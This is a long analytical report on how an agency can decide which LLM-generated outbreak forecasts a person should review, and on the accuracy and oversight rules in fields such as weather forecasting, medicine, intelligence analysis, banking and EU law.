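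Sharing forecasts and reasoning seems to improve accuracy more among different models than among copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three LLMs forecast 202 Metaculus questions, then read one another's forecasts and reasoning and revise their own. Groups of three different models improved their log scores by about 0.02, although the gain was statistically significant in only one of two tests. Groups of three copies did not improve, perhaps because copies share the same biases.

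In Kota's test, however, debate among different models lowered accuracy to about 76%, below that of any of the models alone, because some models that had been right switched to wrong answers that others had stated confidently. The agency should therefore record each model's forecast before any debate, since debate might remove the disagreement that would have prompted a review.

The agency can also compare the model's forecast with an outside one. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared forecasts from ten LLMs, which were not shown market prices, with Kalshi prices on five dates in each of 150 markets. Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 cases. It beat the market in 81% of these cases when the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% when the price was below 10% or above 90%, so a large departure from a strong consensus was usually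 the model's mistake. The cases are not all independent, since each market could appear up to five times, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

The agency has no market price to compare with the LLM's forecast, but it could use a simple statistical model of case counts. A gap between the forecast and this model would be harder to interpret than a gap between the forecast and a market price. A market price near 0% reflects what many people know about the event, while the statistical model may give a probability near 0% only because past case counts were low. Xu and colleagues advise reporting how much evidence forecasters share. Agreement between two systems adds little if both rely on the same news article.

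### Stated confidence

A signal that is easier to collect is the model's stated confidence. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal on 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. Each LLM gave a probability and then a confidence score. Forecasts with higher confidence scores did not generally have lower Brier scores. Variance between repeated answers was more informative, but it distinguished poorly among the most uncertain forecasts.

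Dai and colleagues trained a small LLM on past outcomes and on how much human forecasters had disagreed. For each question, it produces a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single figure. For example, two forecasts may both average 60%, but one may be concentrated near 60% while the other is spread widely. The width of this range tracked forecast errors more consistently than stated confidence or the variance between answers did.

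Some evidence suggests that an LLM's stated confidence can help identify its more accurate forecasts. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 and another LLM predicted how well models would score on benchmarks. The predictions made with high confidence tended to have a lower average error than the full set. The effect was stronger for benchmarks from 2023 and 2024, which may have been more likely to appear in the two LLMs' training data, so their confidence may partly have reflected familiarity with the benchmarks.

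Stated confidence is also ambiguous. High confidence in a forecast of 1.5% could mean that the outbreak almost certainly won't happen, or that further research is unlikely to change the figure. Only the second meaning helps a person choose which forecasts to check. If the model has misread a table, the error will affect both its forecast and its confidence.

Referring the forecasts with the largest expected squared errors would send the analyst the wrong cases, even if the agency could predict squared error perfectly. A correct forecast of 40% has an expected squared error of 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6), while a correct forecast of 1.5% has one of 0.015. The analyst would therefore get the 40% forecast, whose exact value doesn't matter, before the 1.5% forecast, where a review could be worth 0.3 units.

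A record of the model's reasoning and searches may also help a person decide which forecasts to check. *Fail Fast, or Ask* notes that longer reasoning goes with more errors, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. The number of searches is a less clear guide. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude did worst relative to the market after one to three searches, best after four to seven, and slightly worse than the market after 13 or more.

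### Inconsistency and novelty

An analyst can also look for related forecasts that can't all be right. Suppose the model gives districts A and B a 1.2% chance of an outbreak each, but gives a 6% chance that at least one of them has an outbreak. That last figure can't exceed the sum of the other two, 2.4%. To make the three consistent, at least one must change by 1.2 percentage points or more. For example, the analyst could raise A and B to 2.4% each and lower the 6% forecast to 4.8%. Both districts would then be above the shipping threshold, so the pair is a good candidate for review.

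*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by this smallest necessary change, which equals the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about next-day share returns, in 14 overlapping ways for each of 100 share-date combinations. The models' average inconsistency ranged from 0.2 to 20 percentage points. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores (rank correlation 0.91).

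This shows that consistency can help rank models, but finding a given model's bad forecasts is a different task. The earlier tests by Paleka and colleagues also compared forecasters rather than individual forecasts. Inconsistency may also be too common to be a useful warning sign. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, failed Paleka and colleagues' check on opposites for 58% of one set of questions. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold. The agency would do better to refer only inconsistencies that could move a district across 2%.

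An unfamiliar kind of question is a reason to review forecasts even when they are consistent, because a good record on other kinds of questions may not carry over. Dai and colleagues fitted a standard recalibration to one LLM's forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then applied it to the LLM's forecasts on Kalshi questions. The recalibration made the Kalshi forecasts worse, increasing the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 9.7 percentage points to 14.8.

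The agency could list in advance the events that would make its records less relevant, such as a new strain, a flood or a changed case definition. When one occurs, it could then have a person check every affected district whose forecast is close enough to 2% that new information could change the decision.

### Asking about part of a forecast

An analyst may not need to review the whole forecast. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide a judgement into parts and work out which of them to ask a person about. An AI first assesses every part. For a single part, their simplest rule then estimates

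value of asking = β² × Var(h),

where h is the variation in human judgement that the AI's assessments do not predict, and β measures how strongly that variation is related to the final outcome. Both must be large for the question to be worth asking.

Asking a person is useful when their score can't be worked out from the AI's, whatever the size of the disagreement between them. If an AI always scores a paper's clarity two points higher than people do, subtracting two points gives the human score, so nobody needs to ask a person. Asking adds much more when the AI gives nearly every paper the same score while people's scores vary widely.

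Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and the quality of evidence, and predicted each paper's average reviewer score. GPT-5-mini's own scores were wrong by an average of 1.87 points on a ten-point scale. A statistical model based on its ten assessments was wrong by about 0.70. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly lower than the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten without the AI. With two other LLMs, the error with human judgements on three aspects was within 0.013 of the error from full human review.

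The rule chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of those three aspects was as good as a rule that adapted to each paper. Choosing the aspects where the AI and people were most likely to disagree was clearly worse, adding 0.08 to 0.14 to the average error when two aspects could be chosen. Choosing by importance alone (β) was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 tests.

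An LLM extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and no new reviewers took part. The same reviews supplied the scores to predict, which probably made the results look better. When Tan and colleagues used the judgements from one review to predict the other reviewers' scores, judgements on three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement from all ten. The method also minimises squared error, which is not the agency's aim. But the results suggest that the agency might do well to ask local staff the same two or three questions each time, for example whether they know of unreported deaths and whether every clinic is still sending in its figures.

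Such a rule can drop questions that rarely matter but are occasionally vital. Under 4% of the conference reviews discussed ethics, so the rule never selected that topic. Tan and colleagues recommend always asking a person about such topics, which added one question and barely changed the accuracy. The agency should probably keep "Have you seen an illness that you can't identify?" on its list, even though the answer would nearly always be no.

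### How to carry out the check

The analyst should make an estimate before seeing the model's. Tan and colleagues recommend this order because an AI's explanation can anchor a person's judgement. An analyst who has already read a persuasive case for 1.5% may look only for reasons to accept it. The analyst should also give a probability, not just a view on whether to ship, so that the agency can score it and combine it with the model's.

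The choice of cases can weaken this independence. If analysts know they receive only cases with model forecasts between 1% and 4%, they know roughly what the model forecast for each one. Mixing in other cases makes the forecast harder to guess.

After recording the estimate, the analyst can check the model's sources, units and resolution criteria, which is a separate task from changing the probability. Suppose the model gave the district a 40% probability after misreading 12 cases per 100,000 people as 12 per 1,000. The analyst should correct the unit and run the model again instead of guessing how far to lower the probability. Another member of staff could do these checks, because opening the cited pages and comparing dates, case definitions and the forecast period requires care but no forecasting skill.

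If the analyst still wants to override the forecast, they should record the reason. The record could follow the example of Liao and colleagues' ticket-sales system, in which an LLM makes the changes. The system keeps the original forecast in a column that nobody can edit. Each proposed change comes with the event behind it, the dates affected, the direction, the evidence and a level of confidence. The software rejects changes to past data or to dates outside the forecast period.

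When overriding a forecast, a health analyst could write, "The clinic reported five unexplained deaths on Tuesday, and the model's sources do not mention them." Someone can later check this reason and see that the analyst had information the model lacked. They couldn't check a reason like "The figure feels low." Neither Liao and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested whether writing reasons makes overrides more accurate, but an organisation can at least use them to find out which kinds of override work.

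### Scoring the changes

To learn whether overrides help, the agency has to score the original and revised forecasts against the same outcomes. Liao and colleagues' system does this once the actual sales are known and stores the lesson for later forecasts. The agency should compare costs as well as Brier scores. If analysts add n shipments, of which a reach outbreaks, and cancel m shipments to districts of which b have outbreaks, the overrides save

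(50a − n) + (m − 50b).

Suppose that in one year analysts add 60 shipments, three of which reach outbreaks, and cancel 20, one of which would have reached an outbreak. The additions save 90 units and the cancellations lose 30. The agency might then let analysts add shipments on their own but require a second opinion before they cancel one.

A year is too short to be sure whether the analysts' added shipments save money. Even if analysts were good enough to add shipments only where the risk was 4%, there is about a 30% chance that 60 shipments would reach at most one outbreak and appear to lose money. The agency can learn faster by also scoring the analysts' independent estimates for every case they review, including those where the decision stayed the same. If these estimates are consistently worse than the model's, the agency has a reason to give them less weight before it has seen many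 overrides.

### Why some checks should be random

Reviewing only selected forecasts provides no information about the rest. If analysts see only forecasts near 2%, they won't find out that the model gives some districts 0.1% because it can't open their health ministry's website. Tan and colleagues recommend full reviews of a random share of cases because an AI may repeat the same error in many cases that nobody checks. Analysts can also use these reviews to improve the selection rule.

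Suppose that over about two years the agency makes 1,000 forecasts, refers 100 for review, and also checks a random 5% of the other 900. Analysts find faults in 20 of the referred forecasts and in one of the 45 random ones. Each randomly checked forecast represents 20 unreferred ones, so the unreferred group has an estimated 20 faults. That makes 40 faults in all 1,000 forecasts, or 4%, whereas the rate among the referred forecasts alone is 20%. The 4% estimate is very uncertain because the random sample contained only one fault, but half of all faults may be in forecasts that the agency did not refer.

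Random checks are a poor way to catch individual outbreaks. If two of the 900 forecasts had missed an outbreak, the 45 checks would have only about a 10% chance of including either. Random checks are better at finding common faults. If 5% of the unreferred forecasts had a fault that an analyst would recognise, 45 checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty forecast. If they found none, the fault rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%.

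Checking random cases also tests the selection rule. If analysts change the decision as often in random cases as in referred ones, the agency gains nothing from using its signals to choose which cases to refer.

### Workload and deadlines

Referring fewer cases may save less work than it appears to. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read most of a paper whether the questions cover three aspects or ten. Similarly, an analyst who doesn't know a district has to learn about it first, however few forecasts they check there. Asking someone who already works there would avoid much of that work.

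Many referrals will also arrive at once, because outbreaks spread between districts. If one analyst can check four forecasts a day, six referrals in a quiet month take a day and a half. Delay does the most harm at the start of an epidemic, when 32 of the 40 districts might need a check. Those checks would take eight working days.

The analyst could spend less time on each referral, but hurried checks may be worth much less, and people under pressure are more likely to accept the model's answer without reading it. Suppose an hour's work has a 30% chance of finding evidence that raises a 1.5% forecast to 4%, while 20 minutes has a 5% chance. Three quick checks would then be worth 0.15 units in total, half as much as one thorough check. In that case, the agency should keep the checks thorough and drop the referrals with the lowest expected value.

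The agency also needs a rule for cases that nobody has reviewed by the shipping deadline. If it holds every shipment until a person approves it, a backlog of reviews can keep supplies from the districts most likely to need them. Acting on the model's forecast by default avoids this, and an analyst who reviews a case late can still add a shipment.

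## What do established fields and laws require?

Weather services, hospitals, intelligence agencies and banks acted on forecasts long before LLMs could produce them. Their rules usually require someone to check a forecast or the model behind it, but rarely specify how accurate it must be. European law takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems. The health agency therefore can't look up the right hit rate for outbreak forecasts, but it can learn from how these fields score their forecasts.

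### Weather warnings

Weather services keep the best records, because they forecast the same kinds of event every day and soon find out what happened. The US National Weather Service compares its tornado warnings with later storm reports to calculate the hit rate, the average lead time and the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. The expense formula instead uses the false-alarm rate, which is the number of false alarms as a share of all non-events. That rate is hard to calculate for tornadoes because nobody can easily count the times when no tornado occurred.

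The service also sets itself numerical targets, which for several years were a hit rate of about 72%, a false-alarm ratio of about 71% and a lead time of 13 minutes. The health agency's forecaster would meet the hit-rate target, at 80%, but not the false-alarm target, because 93% of the agency's shipments go to districts without an outbreak. Its forecasts still save money overall. To meet the tornado target for false alarms, the agency would have to raise its threshold and would miss more outbreaks.

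A single target can also make a policy change look like better forecasting. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined warnings from 1986 to 2016. In 2012 the false-alarm ratio fell, but so did the hit rate and the lead time. Brooks and Correia attribute these changes to shorter warnings and an apparent effort to reduce false alarms. Forecasters had become less willing to warn, but anyone who followed only the false-alarm ratio would have thought they had become more skilful.

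Some of the best evidence that false alarms do harm beyond the wasted precaution comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths, although areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways too.

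Meteorologists have also measured whether people improve on computer forecasts, as in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014). Over two decades, forecasters at this US center beat two American computer models by 20% to 40% when predicting at least an inch of rain in the next day. They beat the leading European model by 5% to 15%. When forecasting temperatures several days ahead, they generally improved greatly on the computer's figure when they changed it by at least 8°F. This resembles the finding that planners' large adjustments to sales forecasts helped most.

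But the forecasters did not beat the best statistically corrected combination of models available at about the same time. Comparing them only with one model's raw output would therefore have overestimated what they added. The health agency could make the same mistake if it compared its analysts' revisions with a single LLM run when it could have used a recalibrated average of several runs.

AI weather models have since raised the standard people have to beat. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) found in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* that Google DeepMind's GenCast was more skilful than the main European ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that another DeepMind model had predicted the paths of that season's Atlantic storms more accurately than the official forecasts of the US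 National Hurricane Center, whose staff consult many models. This is weaker evidence than the GenCast test because one season contains few storms.

Average scores can also obscure poorer performance in extreme weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the European physics-based model still did better than leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to predict conditions closer to those in their training data. These cases matter most for issuing warnings, so a warning service has reason to keep running the physics-based model and to score extremes separately.

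### Medicine

Medical researchers expect external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods its developers did not use. This checks whether the model has learned patterns specific to one hospital. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for research on prediction models, includes discrimination and calibration among the measures researchers should report. Many studies now add net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at a given threshold. The checklist sets no minimum score, because a risk estimate good enough for ordering a blood test may not justify surgery.

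Hospitals can adopt a model without waiting for such evidence. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a medical records software company, that was meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on data from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

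The model's area under the curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert level that Wong and colleagues tested, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of these alerts were for patients with sepsis.

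By the net-benefit formula, using the alerts is still better than either ignoring them or examining every patient if the decision threshold is between about 5.4% and 12.1%. A doctor with a threshold in that range would be willing to examine between 8 and 18 patients to find one with sepsis. But this calculation counts every sepsis case the model flagged as a benefit, including those that staff had already begun to treat. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, which is one such patient for every 38 alerts.

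*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later found that the model's apparent skill depended heavily on which predictions the researchers counted. The area under the curve was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about chance for those made before the first signs that doctors suspected it. The model's score had partly reflected tests and drugs that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. An outbreak forecaster could look good for the same reason if its inputs showed that officials had already sent an investigation team.

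Epic objected that hospitals could choose a different alert level. That is a fair response to the figures for one level, but it doesn't apply to the low area under the curve, which covers all levels. In 2022, after hospitals had been acting on the original model for years, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

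US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. Fourth, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it, as quoted in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

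None of the four criteria requires a particular level of accuracy. An accurate model that doesn't show its reasons may therefore need the FDA's clearance even when a less accurate one that does show them may not. The fourth criterion would protect patients from errors that a doctor can see, such as a misread test result. It would protect them less from poor calibration, which a doctor can't see in a single patient's forecast, or from an LLM's plausible but unsound explanation.

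The FDA loosened its reading of the criteria on 6 January 2026, after critics complained that the 2022 version imposed conditions not in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), notes that the agency did not ask for public comment and that the new version never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. Neither document would have given the health agency a standard for its district forecasts, which do not concern the diagnosis or treatment of an individual patient.

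### Intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies regulate the language of forecasts more closely than their accuracy. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires analysts to express a probability with one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
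| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These definitions stop one reader from taking "likely" to mean 55% while another takes it to mean 95%. But they are too coarse for the health agency, whose 2% threshold lies inside the lowest band. An analyst would describe both a 1.5% and a 4% risk as "almost no chance", although the agency should ship supplies only for the second. The same problem arises with any threshold inside a band, so an organisation that wants to act on these terms also needs the estimated probability.

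The directive also bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst can judge an event 90% likely but have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence is weak. An LLM's stated confidence is ambiguous in the same way, because it could refer to the likelihood of the event or the strength of the evidence.

The National Intelligence University traces these standards to two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring the agencies to evaluate their reports, including how well they expressed uncertainty. The first version of the directive followed in 2007.

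Each US intelligence agency now has to review samples of its own work against nine tradecraft standards, such as describing sources, considering alternatives and separating evidence from assumptions. The central office runs a wider review and reports to Congress, and an ombuds handles complaints about bias. The eighth standard is to make "accurate judgments and assessments", with no numerical target. Under it, analysts should not avoid hard judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. They should also make their judgements clear enough for someone to check later, although the directive does not require anyone to do so.

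People can still disagree about whether a report was sound after its tradecraft has been reviewed. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 reports to be withdrawn or substantially revised (Lyngaas 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). A presidential advisory board had picked them out from hundreds, and an internal review agreed that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence. A former senior intelligence officer disputes this in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, having found clear judgements, cited reporting and no policy advocacy in the three reports that the CIA released. Whoever is right, this kind of review assesses how analysts reason and write, so it would not show whether events they called likely happened 30% or 70% of the time.

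*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from about six years of a Canadian intelligence unit's reports with what happened. Analysts had given each forecast a probability from a nine-point scale, and experts on each subject tracked the outcomes. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and had a Brier score of 0.074 (lower is better). Using the base rate alone would have scored 0.240. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not.

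These results are better than many people would have expected from political experts, but they don't show that the analysts would beat an LLM. The analysts chose what to forecast, and some of the forecasts may have been easy, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. When they included these with partial scores, the Brier score rose to 0.090. In a separate check, they counted forecasts worded with terms such as "could" or "might" as 50%, which gave a score of 0.097.

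The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected it by multiplying the log-odds of every forecast by 2.2, which is Platt scaling without a constant. This reduced the typical gap between forecasts and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simpler version that used only the unit's original scale worked almost as well.

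That simpler version turned every 10% forecast into 0%. This may be harmless for a reader who wants to know what will probably happen, but the health agency would stop shipping to all those districts. The full correction would turn 10% into 0.8%, which is also below the agency's threshold. The unit's scale had no step between 0% and 10% for rare events.

In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes again found very good calibration and discrimination, and again underconfidence, in 2,013 forecasts that they converted from words into numbers. They could not convert another 1,609. Intelligence organisations seldom measure their forecasting accuracy this way, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to analysts' reluctance to use numbers, a lack of routine outcome tracking, and possibly fear of what the results would show. An agency that begins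 using LLM forecasts can more easily measure accuracy because the software can record a number for every forecast.

### Banking

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced their best-known rules on models, SR 11-7 from 2011. The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts with enough knowledge to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the organisation to have them fixed.

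Under the guidance, banks check the model rather than each forecast. Before first using a model, a bank generally validates it by examining its design and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The bank then monitors the model as customers and markets change. If it urgently needs an unvalidated model, it can limit the model's use or watch it more closely. Models from outside suppliers need validation too, even if the supplier won't reveal how they work, and a similar rule could have helped the hospitals that bought the sepsis model.

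Under the guidance, banks should also use outcomes to evaluate expert judgement when a model depends heavily on it. The same principle supports scoring the health analysts' overrides.

The banking guidance sets no accuracy level, and banks choose their own thresholds for acceptable performance. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly, so it does not apply directly to an LLM forecaster. Another of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave the same reason in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

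The same office partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework refers to AI as "super intelligence", the term the federal government now uses. Under the framework, controls could be stronger where a failure could do more harm, even if the technology is simple. A basic program that can move money may need more control than an advanced one that drafts internal documents.

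Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the two forms of human control. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, so a good average score would not be enough. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), real-time credit decisions are in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second.

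Bank examiners may ask whether reviewers of high-consequence systems have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary or whose supplier updates it. But the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that it does not prescribe a scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier. Two banks could therefore accept very different error rates for the same use.

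### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Many forecasts would fall outside the Act's high-risk category even if people used them to make expensive decisions.

| Use of the forecast | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Whether a central bank will change interest rates | Not high-risk |
| Whether a loan applicant will repay | High-risk |
| Which emergency call should get an ambulance first | High-risk |
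| Whether a patient will develop sepsis | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Whether a suspect will commit another crime | High-risk for police use, and banned if based only on profiling or personality |
| Whether a war will begin, for a national security service | Outside the Act |
| Whether a district will have an outbreak next month | Probably not high-risk |

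The health agency's case is borderline. The Act covers systems that set priorities for emergency first responders, including medical aid, but sending supplies before an outbreak probably doesn't count as emergency response. If the agency used the same forecasts to decide which districts got ambulances, the Act could apply. A listed system is also excluded from the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals.

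Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

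These duties don't generally require someone to approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, an organisation might review selected cases or monitor the system, if that is proportionate to the risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life, but it sets no minimum. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the measure they used in the instructions. This helps buyers only if the measure suits the decision. For example, if outbreaks occur in 1% of cases, a provider could truthfully declare 99% accuracy for a system that never predicts one. The Act asks the European Commission to encourage better benchmarks and methods of measurement.

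An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because technical standards were not ready. Those standards may eventually define accuracy more precisely for particular uses.

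### Decisions about individuals

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to some forecasts about people. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

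A token human review does not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. An organisation therefore can't always avoid the rule by calling its output a forecast and leaving the final decision to somebody else.

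Article 22 has no accuracy level either, and it would not cover the agency's district forecasts, which aren't decisions about identifiable people.

### Rules that do name a number

Few rules set a numerical level of accuracy. The AI Act, the GDPR, Directive 203 and the US banking guidance do not, but the tornado targets and the international standards for aviation weather do. The aviation standards list "operationally desirable" accuracies. For example, airport forecasts should give the wind direction to within 20 degrees in 80% of cases. In both cases, a service may still issue a forecast that might fall short of these levels.

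Medicine has firmer numbers for some products that measure or diagnose. The FDA's 2020 guidance on home glucose meters recommends that 95% of readings fall within 15% of a laboratory result, and 99% within 20%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor. The researchers decided in advance that the system should detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it. The developers of these products could check each result against a laboratory test or an expert reading of images, without waiting for a future event.

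The clearest exception for forecasts is in banking. Since the 1990s, international rules from the Basel Committee have tied a bank's capital requirement to the accuracy of its value-at-risk model. Each day, the model forecasts a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators count the days when losses exceed the forecast over 250 trading days. An accurate model would average 2.5 such days. Up to four bring no penalty, five to nine can raise the capital requirement, and ten or more raise it by a third.

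Even this test gives limited evidence of accuracy. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more in a year. A model whose true exception rate is 2%, twice what it should be, has a 44% chance of four or fewer. Regulators accept these errors because they can respond in steps and test again the next year. The health agency would learn far less from the same test because it has about five outbreaks a year instead of 250 trading days.

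The rule may also encourage exaggerated forecasts, since a bank that overstates its risk has fewer exceptions. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at Canadian banks. Accurate models would have produced about 74 exceptions, but there were only two. The penalty can't fully explain this, because overstating risk also ties up capital. The banks also seem to have underestimated how far gains in one market offset losses in another. Still, a test that counts only one kind of error can't detect the other kind. If the health agency judged its system only by missed outbreaks, a system that recommended a shipment everywhere would pass.

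Numerical standards seem to work best where outcomes arrive quickly and often and errors have similar consequences for all users, as with glucose readings. A general law on AI covers uses as different as loans, ambulances and exams, so a single number would be too strict for some and too lax for others. But if the law asks only for "appropriate" accuracy, that may come to mean whatever accuracy the seller has achieved. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by requiring each organisation to state a threshold, the consequences of error used to set it, and the evidence that the system meets it.

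### Can reviewers do what the rules expect?

If a rule sets no accuracy level, much of the protection depends on the people who oversee the system. The legal scholar Ben Green argues against relying on them in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. All of them rely on people being able to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and improve the result.

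Green finds little evidence for that assumption. People follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often can't judge an algorithm's quality. Telling them about automation bias does not reliably remove it. He also argues that such rules can do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who approves its output. The official then takes the blame for an error they had little chance of finding, and the people who chose the system avoid the blame.

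He would instead put the burden on the organisation. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence. The health agency would have to test whether analysts improve the outbreak forecasts before promising that their review will keep people safe.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person in a decision. A person can also explain the decision, treat those affected with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. For example, an official who explains a refused loan may be useful without making the credit score more accurate. These roles are a good reason not to remove people altogether, but they don't justify a rule that relies on people to catch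 mistakes. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role a person has and to give that person the means to perform it.

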